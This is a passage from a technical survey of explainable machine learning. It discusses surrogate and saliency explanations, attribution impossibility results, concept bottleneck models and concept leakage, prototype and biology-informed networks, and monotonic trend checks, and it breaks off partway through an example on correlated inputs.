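Later work has tried to measure the gap between a model and its explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines the smallest error an explanation can have without exceeding a given complexity. This minimum never increases when more complexity is allowed, but it doesn't show which inputs an explanation gets wrong.

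Step 1 is true of LIME and other surrogate models, which imitate the original, but not of every explanation. Suppose the hospital flags patients with a risk above 25%. Someone who studies the model might report that it flags everyone aged 75 or over with low oxygen. This rule has no exceptions, because even a 75-year-old with low oxygen and asthma has a risk of 28%. It is much simpler than the formula, but it doesn't cover the other patients.

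The last step is the weakest. Suppose a surrogate for the hospital model leaves out the combined term, and one patient in ten is at least 75 and has low oxygen. The surrogate is exactly right for the other nine and too low by 0.8 for the tenth. A doctor who knows this can safely use it for a 50-year-old. For the 80-year-old with asthma, it gives a risk of 18% instead of 33%, and anyone can discover this error by running both models. In this example, an explanation that is wrong for some patients is unreliable only if nobody can find out which ones.

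Rudin points out that a surrogate can match a model's predictions while relying on different features, so comparing their outputs does not show whether the surrogate gives the model's real reasons. Most models for predicting reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Since race is correlated with both, a fairly accurate surrogate could predict arrest from race. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model, with race as one of its inputs, of the scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. It accused COMPAS of depending on race even among people of the same age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with the other two. To test the surrogate's reasons, an auditor would have to change race in the original model's input and leave everything else the same, which outsiders cannot easily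 do because COMPAS is proprietary.

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) extends her criticism to systems built on language models, and argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation and not the model. This criticism is fair for the line that LIME fits. But "this patient's score would be −2.5 at the age of 60" is a claim about the model itself, and running the model can refute it.

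### Maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a minimum test for saliency maps. A network's weights contain everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when random numbers replace those weights. The team randomised trained networks cumulatively, layer by layer from the output, and compared the new maps with the originals. In a second version of the test, they randomised a single layer at a time and left the others as trained.

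Gradient and GradCAM maps changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the image's pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map regardless of what the network computes.

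In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the correct answers in the training data and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled answers. Such a network has learned nothing about what the images show, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Yet guided backpropagation highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. People tend to find these outlines plausible because they would look at the object too.

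A method that fails the test can't be used to debug a network, but one that passes can still produce maps that misrepresent the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same test to a new image classifier and finds that its maps change considerably. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but the test only shows that the maps depend on the weights.

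Another criticism is that the test fails methods too easily. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the data. In its experiments, networks learned to recognise only one object in images that contained more than one, such as a digit and a shape. The maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network, and even guided backpropagation passed the test. In an ordinary photograph with a single object, a map of the edges can look much like a map of the relevant region, so the original test could not easily distinguish them.

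### Searching for an unknown fault

Post-hoc explanations have exposed faults in networks. In a well-known demonstration, LIME showed that a network was recognising wolves by the snow in the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people would find such a fault if they didn't know what to look for.

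They created the faults themselves, so they knew the right answer. For example, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. The other two signals were stripes and a blurred background, also added to the images in one class. The tasks also included knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the tagged class, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for each of the three signals.

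Researchers tested three kinds of explanation on normal networks and on faulty ones that relied on a signal such as a tag, stripes or a blurred background. The explanations were saliency maps, rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies. When the researchers knew about the fault, the maps and the concept method could detect a visible signal such as a tag or stripes, but were less effective for the blurred background. When the test images did not contain the signal, none of the methods reliably distinguished faulty networks from normal ones. The maps also wrongly suggested that normal networks relied on the tag.

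A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, produced similar results. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, some with explanations and some without, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. One randomly chosen group received a warning about possible spurious signals. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect that the classifier relied on such signals. In the warned group, only the concept method helped, and only when the signals were visible.

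This supports Rudin's last step for one important use. A developer can confirm a suspicion with these tools, but an explanation that reveals no faults is not evidence that the network has none. The study covered only image classifiers, and its conclusion is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for comparing different types of explanation in the same situation, and according to its subtitle, some of them may detect unknown spurious correlations after all.

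### Disagreement and the impossibility theorems

When two methods give different attributions for the same prediction, users have to decide which one to believe. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about this and compared popular methods on real data. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners tended to improvise rules for choosing between them. In the hospital table, 1.0, 1.8 and 1.4 are all correct, so a conflict does not necessarily mean that one method is wrong. The problem arises when a user mistakes the answer to one question for the answer to another.

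Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this mistake can be serious for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

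The user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes within a certain range around its present value. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within the range with simple straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this condition.

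Under these assumptions, any rule for inferring the behaviour from the attribution satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the user wants to tell whether an output is rising or falling. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a falling output, and specificity is the probability of recognising a rising one, each taken for the model where it is lowest. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can do better than guessing.

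When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the output minus the average output. Suppose a model based only on age gives an 80-year-old a score of −2, and the average score is −3. Age's attribution is +1, whether the score rises or falls between the ages of 78 and 82. If the 80-year-old's score equalled the average, the attribution would be zero, however steeply the score changed around that age. Yet Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

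The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that attributions mislead for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied typical cases. They proved that for a family of very simple curves with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the attributions could predict which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the feature mattered at all.

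SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image test is severe because it treats each pixel as a separate feature, and few users would ask about a single pixel. The tabular results are more relevant to the hospital, where someone may well ask what would happen if one value changed.

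The researchers recommend answering such questions directly, by changing the input and running the model. To find out whether a feature matters, one can try n random values and look for a change in output larger than ε. If the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, and the values extend a distance δ from the current one, this test gives no false alarms and detects a relevant feature with a probability of at least:

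1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The computation needed rises exponentially with the number of features tested together. In one example, detecting a joint effect of ten pixels more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs. Partial dependence, a related technique, changes a feature in many cases and averages the results.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can't represent even some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead. The original hospital table does something similar by giving the combination of low oxygen and old age its own row.

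### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues ask what a single explanation reveals about a model's other predictions. Suppose that a doctor knows the patient's score and has a general idea of what kind of function the model is. Many functions of that kind would give the patient the same score. Fewer of them would also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less flexible than the first, where flexibility means the ability to fit random labels on n other inputs:

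Rₙ(functions with the same score and explanation) < Rₙ(functions with the same score)

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, the standard measure of this ability. An explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out nothing. The constant-feature network's explanation is uninformative for the same reason.

Whether other explanations are informative depends on how complex the model might be. Some of the results concern decision trees, which make predictions through a sequence of yes-or-no questions.

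| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Rule with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Rule without exceptions | – | a decision tree of any depth |
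| Some altered case with a different decision | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| The nearest altered case with a different decision | – | a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

The results for SHAP and rules with exceptions hold when n is large enough. The gradient result is easiest to see in the hospital model. If the doctor knows that the score changes linearly with age, a gradient of 0.05 determines the score at every age. But if the doctor knows only that the score is a smooth function of age, it might behave quite differently just a month above or below the patient's age.

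The last two rows concern counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Telling the 80-year-old that the hospital would not have flagged them at 70 doesn't tell them whether it would have flagged them at 78. The nearest case with a different decision is more useful because every closer case must receive the same decision as the original. But finding it requires a guarantee that no closer one exists, and practical software only searches for some nearby case. Rules are also hard to guarantee for a large network. The rule for patients aged 75 or over is easy to prove from the hospital formula, but testing a large network on a sample of patients can only show that exceptions are rare.

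Under Günther and colleagues' criterion, an attribution can be correct and still uninformative. When a model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, SHAP recovers each curve's contribution exactly, relative to its average. But if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, a contribution at one point shows nothing about the contribution at the next, so the explanation counts as uninformative. Someone might object that the explanation only has to cover one decision. Günther and colleagues reply that all these methods examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, and that judging a method requires considering how its explanations relate to one another. The objection is reasonable for a doctor with a single patient, but not for an auditor who wants to know how the model treats people in general.

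The theorems still allow a gradient explanation to be informative if it comes with a guarantee that explanations change only slowly within a certain distance of the input, provided that the model's slope is limited. This is another reason to demand stability, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried to build into their networks. Accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist, so the necessary smoothness is achievable, but nobody has established how much is enough in practice. Without guarantees of stability, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine using current local post-hoc methods for audits or high-risk applications.

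### Testing claims by running the model

Providers can also make models produce misleading explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many queries an outside auditor needs to check a provider's explanations.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) proposes FAX, a method that makes testing part of producing the explanation. It deals with systems in which a language model runs tools such as SHAP on another model and describes the results in ordinary sentences. Such descriptions can make unreliable attributions sound convincing. FAX splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the input and running the model being explained, with up to three tests per claim. It removes or rewrites claims that fail, and omits those it could not settle or marks them as uncertain.

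Kim and colleagues tried this on programs trained to play Crafter, a computer game about survival and gathering resources. A draft explanation might be that a program made a stone pickaxe in order to collect iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene, and if the program still makes the pickaxe, the explanation is refuted.

To score an explanation, a language model uses it to make five predictions about what the program would do in altered scenes, and the program then plays those scenes. Across 41 scenarios, an average of 46% of the predictions were correct for FAX, compared with 20% for the best alternative, a dashboard of standard tools. Explanations that language models wrote without testing them on the program scored between 14% and 18%, although they scored 96% or more for fluency. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without testing it gave 18%. The improvement therefore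 seems to come from running the program rather than from rewriting the text.

More than half of the predictions for FAX were still wrong. The comparison also favours FAX somewhat, because the benchmark alters scenes with the same tool that FAX uses to check its claims. Since the predictions come from the explanation itself, a simple explanation may also be tested on easier predictions than an ambitious one. However, FAX's explanations were rated as informative as those of the best alternative, so its advantage did not come from giving less informative explanations. On three standard tabular datasets, FAX was only about as good as earlier systems. Kim and colleagues found that a language model can score well on such familiar data by guessing the correct answer, without learning anything from the explanation about the model being explained.

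## Explaining in the terms of the input domain

Doctors who act on a network's output want reasons in medical terms. An explanation provides them if it uses concepts the field already has, and if the network uses those concepts as the field does. Suppose a network explains its grading of a knee X-ray with a score labelled "bone spur". Any radiologist will recognize the medical term, but the network uses the concept as radiologists do only if the score is high when they would see a spur and low when they would not. The score must also carry no information beyond what the label covers, and the predicted severity must depend on it.

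A familiar label does not guarantee any of this. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a network with a concept called "young" whose score encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the network predict that the person in the picture is male. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) describe their system for explaining suspected payment fraud in the terms that fraud analysts use, but concede that the network need not rely on what those terms mean.

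### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, then computes its output from that list alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the X-ray, ĉ is the list of predicted concept scores and ŷ is the predicted severity. The function f never receives the image. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary networks into bottleneck models by giving one layer one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

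They compared three ways of training the two stages. In an independent bottleneck, g learns to predict concepts from images, and f learns to predict severity from the concept values that people recorded. In a sequential bottleneck, f learns from g's predictions instead. A joint bottleneck trains both stages together by minimising:

error in ŷ + λ × (error in ĉ)

A small λ lets the network sacrifice the accuracy of the concepts for a better final prediction.

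The knee data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who had or were at risk of the disease. The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 knee observations, each with a severity grade from 0 to 3 and labels for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second task was to classify 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

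| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the X-rays, which radiologists grade using these same concepts. It lowered accuracy on the birds by two to seven percentage points.

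The basic test of a bottleneck is how accurately it predicts the concepts. The bird models got about 3% of the concepts wrong, and the knee models' typical error was about 0.53 standard deviations. When Koh and colleagues used a linear model for each concept to predict it from the internal activity of ordinary networks, the errors were higher, at 9% for birds and 0.68 standard deviations for knees. A self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts, also had an error of 0.68 on the knees. Developers who know which concepts practitioners use do better to train the network on them than to look for them afterwards.

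Training on concepts can also make a network less dependent on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, then swapped the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appeared against many backgrounds during training. Both error rates are very high, and Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to reduce this dependence.

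### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can set the spur score to its true value and run f again. The new output shows how much the mistake affected the prediction. This also tests the explanation, because correcting concepts should improve predictions if the network uses them the way radiologists do.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck was slightly worse than the others without corrections but best when all ten concepts were corrected, because its second stage had learned from recorded values. A joint model with a λ of 0.01 became slightly worse after correction. Concept accuracy did not fully predict how much corrections helped. Replacing the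 small network in the second stage with a linear formula made corrections less effective, even though the concepts were just as accurate, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

The recorded values make the gains look larger than they would be in a clinic. The Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed most of the concepts only in people who had reached a certain severity in at least one knee, and researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A recorded zero may therefore be a sign of a low grade, whatever the X-ray shows. For the birds, Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every member of a species the same concept values, so each correction supplied a typical property of the right species. They call these results optimistic.

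Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested less reliable correctors. They generated pictures of fictional robots and chose the rule by which body parts determined each robot's type, so they knew the correct concepts and rule. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A bottleneck with the right concepts classified 84.5% correctly on its own and 92.0% after perfect correction of every concept. With a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, its accuracy rose to 88.6% when the expert corrected at most one uncertain concept per robot, but only to 86.0% when the expert replaced every concept score. Such an expert sometimes replaces correct scores with wrong ones, so it helps to ask only about uncertain concepts.

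It also matters which concepts the corrector gets wrong. A language model got 80% of the concepts right overall, like the simulated expert, but it could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept the network most often needed help with. On average, the language model's corrections achieved 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the expert's.

### Concept leakage

A bottleneck can predict every concept correctly and still pass other information through the scores, which is called concept leakage. This is possible because a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or a no.

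Suppose that arthritis is severe if the knee has a bone spur, a narrow joint space or both, but the network's only concept is "bone spur". Patients are equally likely to have neither sign, only a spur, only a narrow joint space, or both. The network treats a spur score of 0.5 or more as "spur present", and its second stage predicts severe arthritis whenever the score is at least 0.3.

| Patient | Spur score | Concept prediction | Predicted severity | Prediction after the score is set to 0 or 1 |
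|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 0.1 | no spur | not severe | not severe |
| Narrow joint only | 0.4 | no spur | severe | not severe |
| Spur only | 0.7 | spur | severe | severe |
| Both findings | 0.9 | spur | severe | severe |

All four concept predictions and all four severity predictions are correct, but the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 is unrelated to spurs. If a radiologist agrees that the second patient has no spur and enters a zero, the diagnosis incorrectly changes from severe to not severe. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, although the radiologist only confirmed what the network had predicted.

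Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with a concepts-task leakage score (CTL). For one concept, it is:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the answer y, and I is mutual information, which Elton also used. The formula compares the predicted score ĉ with the true concept c. In the example, knowing whether a spur is truly present removes 38% of the uncertainty about severity, while knowing the network's spur score removes all of it, so the CTL is 0.62. A companion score measures how much extra information each concept score carries about the other concepts.

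Such measures can reveal problems that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on an artificial dataset. Both predicted more than 99% of the concepts and about 99% of the answers correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy and the other lost 30 percentage points. The model that lost accuracy had the higher CTL. Across eight versions of five datasets, including birds and skin lesions, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost through correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

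CTL considers one concept at a time, so it would miss information that two scores reveal only in combination. It can also indicate leakage where a radiologist would see none. If the label records only whether a spur is present, a score that rises with the spur's size may predict severity better than the label does, but size is part of what radiologists mean by a spur. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another measure based on information theory. They tested it mainly on synthetic data and found that the measure's stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

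The safest remedy is to train the two stages separately and pass only zeros and ones between them. Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in such models. Increasing λ also reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, and above a λ of about 10, training often failed to produce good predictions. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with a list of numbers. They are often as accurate as ordinary networks, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these representations tend to increase leakage. Parisini and colleagues also conclude that these models favour accuracy over interpretability.

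### When a needed concept is missing

Leakage is often a sign that the vocabulary is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues imagine a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and none of the concepts covers this. If the biopsy contains any hint of spread, training rewards the network for encoding it in the tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade also deletes the hint.

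Preventing leakage does not make up for the missing concept. In one of the robot experiments, the training pictures contained six of the ten foot shapes, and the vocabulary listed only those six. About 40% of the test robots had one of the other shapes, so every foot concept was false for them. Once every listed concept had been corrected, the bottleneck classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the rest. With the complete vocabulary, the figures were 91% and 93%.

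Koh and colleagues discuss adding a side channel, a direct connection from the image to the output. This can restore accuracy, but the side channel may also carry information about the listed concepts, in which case correcting a concept would not remove its whole effect. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that let extra information through, including concept embeddings. With the incomplete vocabulary, none beat the ordinary network even after perfect correction. The concept embeddings did contain information about the unfamiliar feet, but a model trained on the familiar ones could not decode it.

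### Who chooses and labels the concepts

Radiologists had settled on the knee concepts long before anyone trained a network on them, but the developers still chose which ones to use. They dropped eight of the 18 available findings, such as cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. This left too few examples to learn from, and including these findings made the grades less accurate. As a result, a cyst can never appear in the network's explanations, even when the patient has one.

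The bird labels came from crowdworkers with no expertise in birds. Some called a belly red where others called it reddish-brown. Majority voting removed many such disagreements, along with real differences between males and females or young and old birds. Yet Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020 used this dataset.

Concept labels are scarce because labelling ten concepts for an X-ray takes ten judgements instead of one. Koh and colleagues found that their bottleneck model for knee X-rays needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. But recording ten concepts and a grade for a quarter of the X-rays still takes 2.75 times as many labels as grading all of them. The extra labelling is worthwhile if new X-rays are hard to obtain, or if a radiologist already looking at the image can add the concepts quickly.

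Balayan and colleagues tried to reduce the work of labelling by reusing an old fraud-detection system. Fraud analysts helped them draw up a list of concepts, such as "suspicious email" and "good customer history". Specialists then supervised 300 links between the old system's rules and these concepts. For example, a rule for users who had tried several cards in a week was linked to "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". This labelled 9.3 million transactions without anyone reading them. Their network, JOEL, learned to predict the concepts and computed its fraud decision from the concept layer.

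JOEL predicted the rule-based labels well, with an average AUC of 0.84. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random case with the concept above a random case without it. Three analysts then labelled 1,561 transactions by hand. Balayan and colleagues kept 561 of these for testing, and on those the average AUC was only 0.54, barely better than guessing. The two tests used different transactions, so harder cases may account for part of the drop. But for "suspicious items", the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.29, so the network tended to rank transactions in the opposite order to the analysts. The network had learned what the old rules flagged, which differed from what the analysts meant by the same words.

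Further training on the other 1,000 hand-labelled transactions raised the average to 0.61 and "suspicious items" to 0.71. Scores fell for four concepts, including "suspicious customer", which went from 0.46 to 0.36. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the analysts understood some concepts differently. The analysts also made mistakes about fraud, with accuracies between 60% and 64% in a small trial.

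Developers can also let other AI models choose or label the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues had CLIP, a model that matches images with text, label the robot concepts. Correcting every concept then reduced the bottleneck's accuracy from 72% to 54%. When a language model had written the concepts, accuracy fell from 73% to 64%. To find out why, they rounded the networks' own concept scores to zero or one. This changed none of the yes-or-no answers, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The networks had been relying on leakage, just as the network in the knee example relies on the difference between 0.1 and 0.4.

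### Prototype networks

Experts sometimes explain a judgement by pointing to a similar case instead of naming a concept. ProtoPNet, a network design from 2019, does something comparable with images. It stores a set of prototypes for each class, such as a patch of wing from a training photograph of a particular bird. When it classifies a new photograph, it finds the patch closest to each prototype and converts the distance d into a similarity:

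similarity = ln[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε, such as 0.0001, prevents division by zero. A patch with a squared distance of 0.1 has a similarity of 2.4, and one with a squared distance of 1 has a similarity of 0.7. The network multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each class. Users see the new patch next to the stored one, and nobody has to label concepts.

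ProtoPNet's weakness is that it measures distance between lists of numbers computed by earlier layers, not between the patches as people see them. A birdwatcher may notice matching white bars on two wings when the small distance comes from the wings' colour or the blurred leaves behind them. The numbers for a patch can also depend on parts of the image outside the box that the user sees.

Researchers can test this by showing people pairs of patches and comparing their similarity ratings with the network's. If people see no resemblance where the network has computed a high similarity, the explanation fails for its users. Agreement is weaker evidence, because it shows that the match is plausible but not that the white bars produced the high similarity. To check that, researchers have to remove the bars from the picture without changing the colour or background, then compute the similarity again.

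### Networks wired like biology

Biologists have catalogued the functions of thousands of genes and the pathways in which they work together. A biology-informed network assigns each internal unit to one of these functions or pathways and connects the units accordingly. In *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) reviewed 42 studies and found that researchers use biological knowledge to prepare the data, design the network and check the results.

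Bourgeais, Zehraoui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep GONet*, built a network that distinguishes cancerous from healthy tissue by measuring gene activity. Its six hidden layers follow six levels of the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that runs from specific functions to general ones. A third of the measurements had no entry in the catalogue, so connecting only known relations would have discarded them. Deep GONet instead keeps every possible connection and adds a penalty during training:

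penalty = α × (sum of the squared weights on connections not in the catalogue)

Only 0.05% of the 90 million connections are in the catalogue. With the penalty that Bourgeais and colleagues chose, these connections had average weights about 1,000 times larger than the others. The network was 92.5% accurate, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary network. On a second dataset, where the task was to identify the type of cancer, it was 97.0% accurate, compared with 96.2% for the ordinary network. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on the first dataset fell to 66%, which is what a network would get by calling every sample cancerous. Bourgeais and colleagues conclude that some connections outside the catalogue are necessary. But with a somewhat weaker penalty, some training runs reached about 90% while others failed completely, so difficulties in training may also have contributed to the drop.

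They also tested whether the units matched their names. For each of the 1,574 units in the first hidden layer, they kept only the measurements for one function's genes, set the rest to zero and recorded how strongly the unit responded. They repeated this for every function. A correctly named unit should respond most strongly to the genes for the function it is named after.

| Response of the unit | Units |
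|---|---|
| Strongest for its own genes | 850 |
| Positive for its own genes, but stronger for others | 121 |
| None for its own genes, but positive for others | 12 |
| None for any set of genes | 591 |

Most of the silent units hardly affected the predictions, but the 12 units that responded only to other genes had more influence. One of them, named after the regulation of a signalling molecule, ranked 15th in its layer for influence on the predictions. Of the 1,000 strongest input connections that were not in the catalogue, 890 went to this unit. Bourgeais and colleagues think that training had repurposed such units to carry information from genes with no known function. Like a leaking concept score, the unit carries information that its name does not describe. Even for the 850 units that passed, the test shows only that they respond to the right genes, not that the biological function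 was active in the patient.

Researchers often rank the units by importance and treat the top ones as biological findings. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) examined how far such rankings can be trusted in P-NET, a network that uses the mutations of 1,013 prostate cancer patients to predict whether each patient's cancer has spread. Its units stand for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways.

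First, they trained P-NET 50 more times with different random starting weights. The new networks were about as accurate as the published one, and many importance scores stayed similar, but others changed considerably. In two layers, the published network's most important unit ranked second in the new networks. Another model, DTox, was much less stable, with correlations between the importance scores of pairs of training runs ranging from −0.98 to 0.98. Only one of the 25 biology-informed models in their review had come with repeated training runs.

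In one test, P-NET was given artificial data in which every input predicted the answer perfectly. No gene was more informative than any other, yet some units consistently received much higher scores. The differences came from the wiring, because a unit with more routes from the inputs receives more information.

In a third experiment, they shuffled the patients' outcomes so that there was nothing real to learn. The resulting importance scores still correlated with the original ones at 0.48. A well-studied gene tends to have more known connections, so it can rank highly in a network that has learned nothing about the disease. Wysocka and colleagues describe comparing results with existing knowledge as a way to check their credibility, but this would not expose the error, because a well-known cancer gene looks right at the top of the list whether the data or the network's built-in connections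 put it there.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore subtract the scores for shuffled outcomes from the original scores. The gene AR, which is central to prostate cancer, remained important. TP53, which has many functions and often distorts computational analyses, received a negative score. Its high ranking in P-NET is thus not evidence that it matters in prostate cancer, although it may still be relevant.

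They then trained P-NET on four types of cancer. The correlations between the importance scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. Esser-Skala and Fortelny take this as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each disease. Subtracting one noisy score from another also weakens correlations, so part of the drop may be due to noise.

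## Checking that outputs follow known trends

A trend check tests whether a network's outputs change as experts expect when an input changes. The expected trend needs to be specific enough for a test to refute, so it should name an input, a range, a population and a direction. "Risk rises with age" is too vague. A complete claim would be that, for pneumonia patients aged 18 to 100 at a given hospital, raising the age while leaving the other inputs unchanged never lowers the predicted risk.

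This example requires the trend to hold for every case. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, define a function as monotonic (non-decreasing) in one input if, for any two values a ≤ b of that input and any values of the others:

f(a, others) ≤ f(b, others)

A function that ignores its input also satisfies this definition, so an auditor who expects age to matter must check that the output changes with age.

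A weaker claim is that the trend holds on average. Suppose that a modified hospital model adds 0.5 to the score for asthma in patients under 75 and subtracts 0.7 in older patients, and that 80% of patients are under 75. On average, asthma raises the score by 0.26, as doctors would expect. But it lowers the score for one patient in five. The average may be good enough for forecasting the hospital's total deaths, but not for deciding how to treat an 80-year-old.

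### Individual curves and partial dependence

To see how a network f responds to one input, we can vary that input for a single case and plot the output. If rᵢ stands for the other inputs of case i, its individual curve is:

Cᵢ(x) = f(x, rᵢ)

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting one such curve for every case. They call these individual conditional expectation plots. Partial dependence, an older technique, averages the curves over all n cases:

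PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, rᵢ)

An average can hide a strong trend. Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 generated cases in which the outcome rose steeply with one input when a second input was positive, and fell equally steeply when the second input was negative. The model's partial dependence curve, which averages the curves for individual cases, was nearly flat, as if the first input did not matter, but the individual curves clearly rose or fell.

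A similar pattern appeared in data on Boston house prices. The average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat, but the predicted price tended to rise with age in districts where homes had many rooms and to fall in the other districts.

*VINE* (2019) points out that the individual curves cover one another when there are many cases. Goldstein and colleagues also plot the slope of each curve, which makes reversals easier to see. If the expected trend is upward, any negative slope is a violation.

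### When inputs are correlated

Like SHAP, individual curves and partial dependence can require the network to process combinations of inputs that never occur. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for the insurance industry, gives the example of height and weight. To calculate partial dependence at a height of 1.80 m, the software assigns that height to everyone in the data, even people who weigh 10 kg. The training data included no one with that combination, so the network's outputs for it can be wrong and distort the curve.

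Suppose that a hospital rates each patient's breathlessness twice, a minute apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two ratings, a and b, never differ by more than 0.05. The correct score is a + b, but the network has learned:

f(a, b) = a + b + 2(a − b)²

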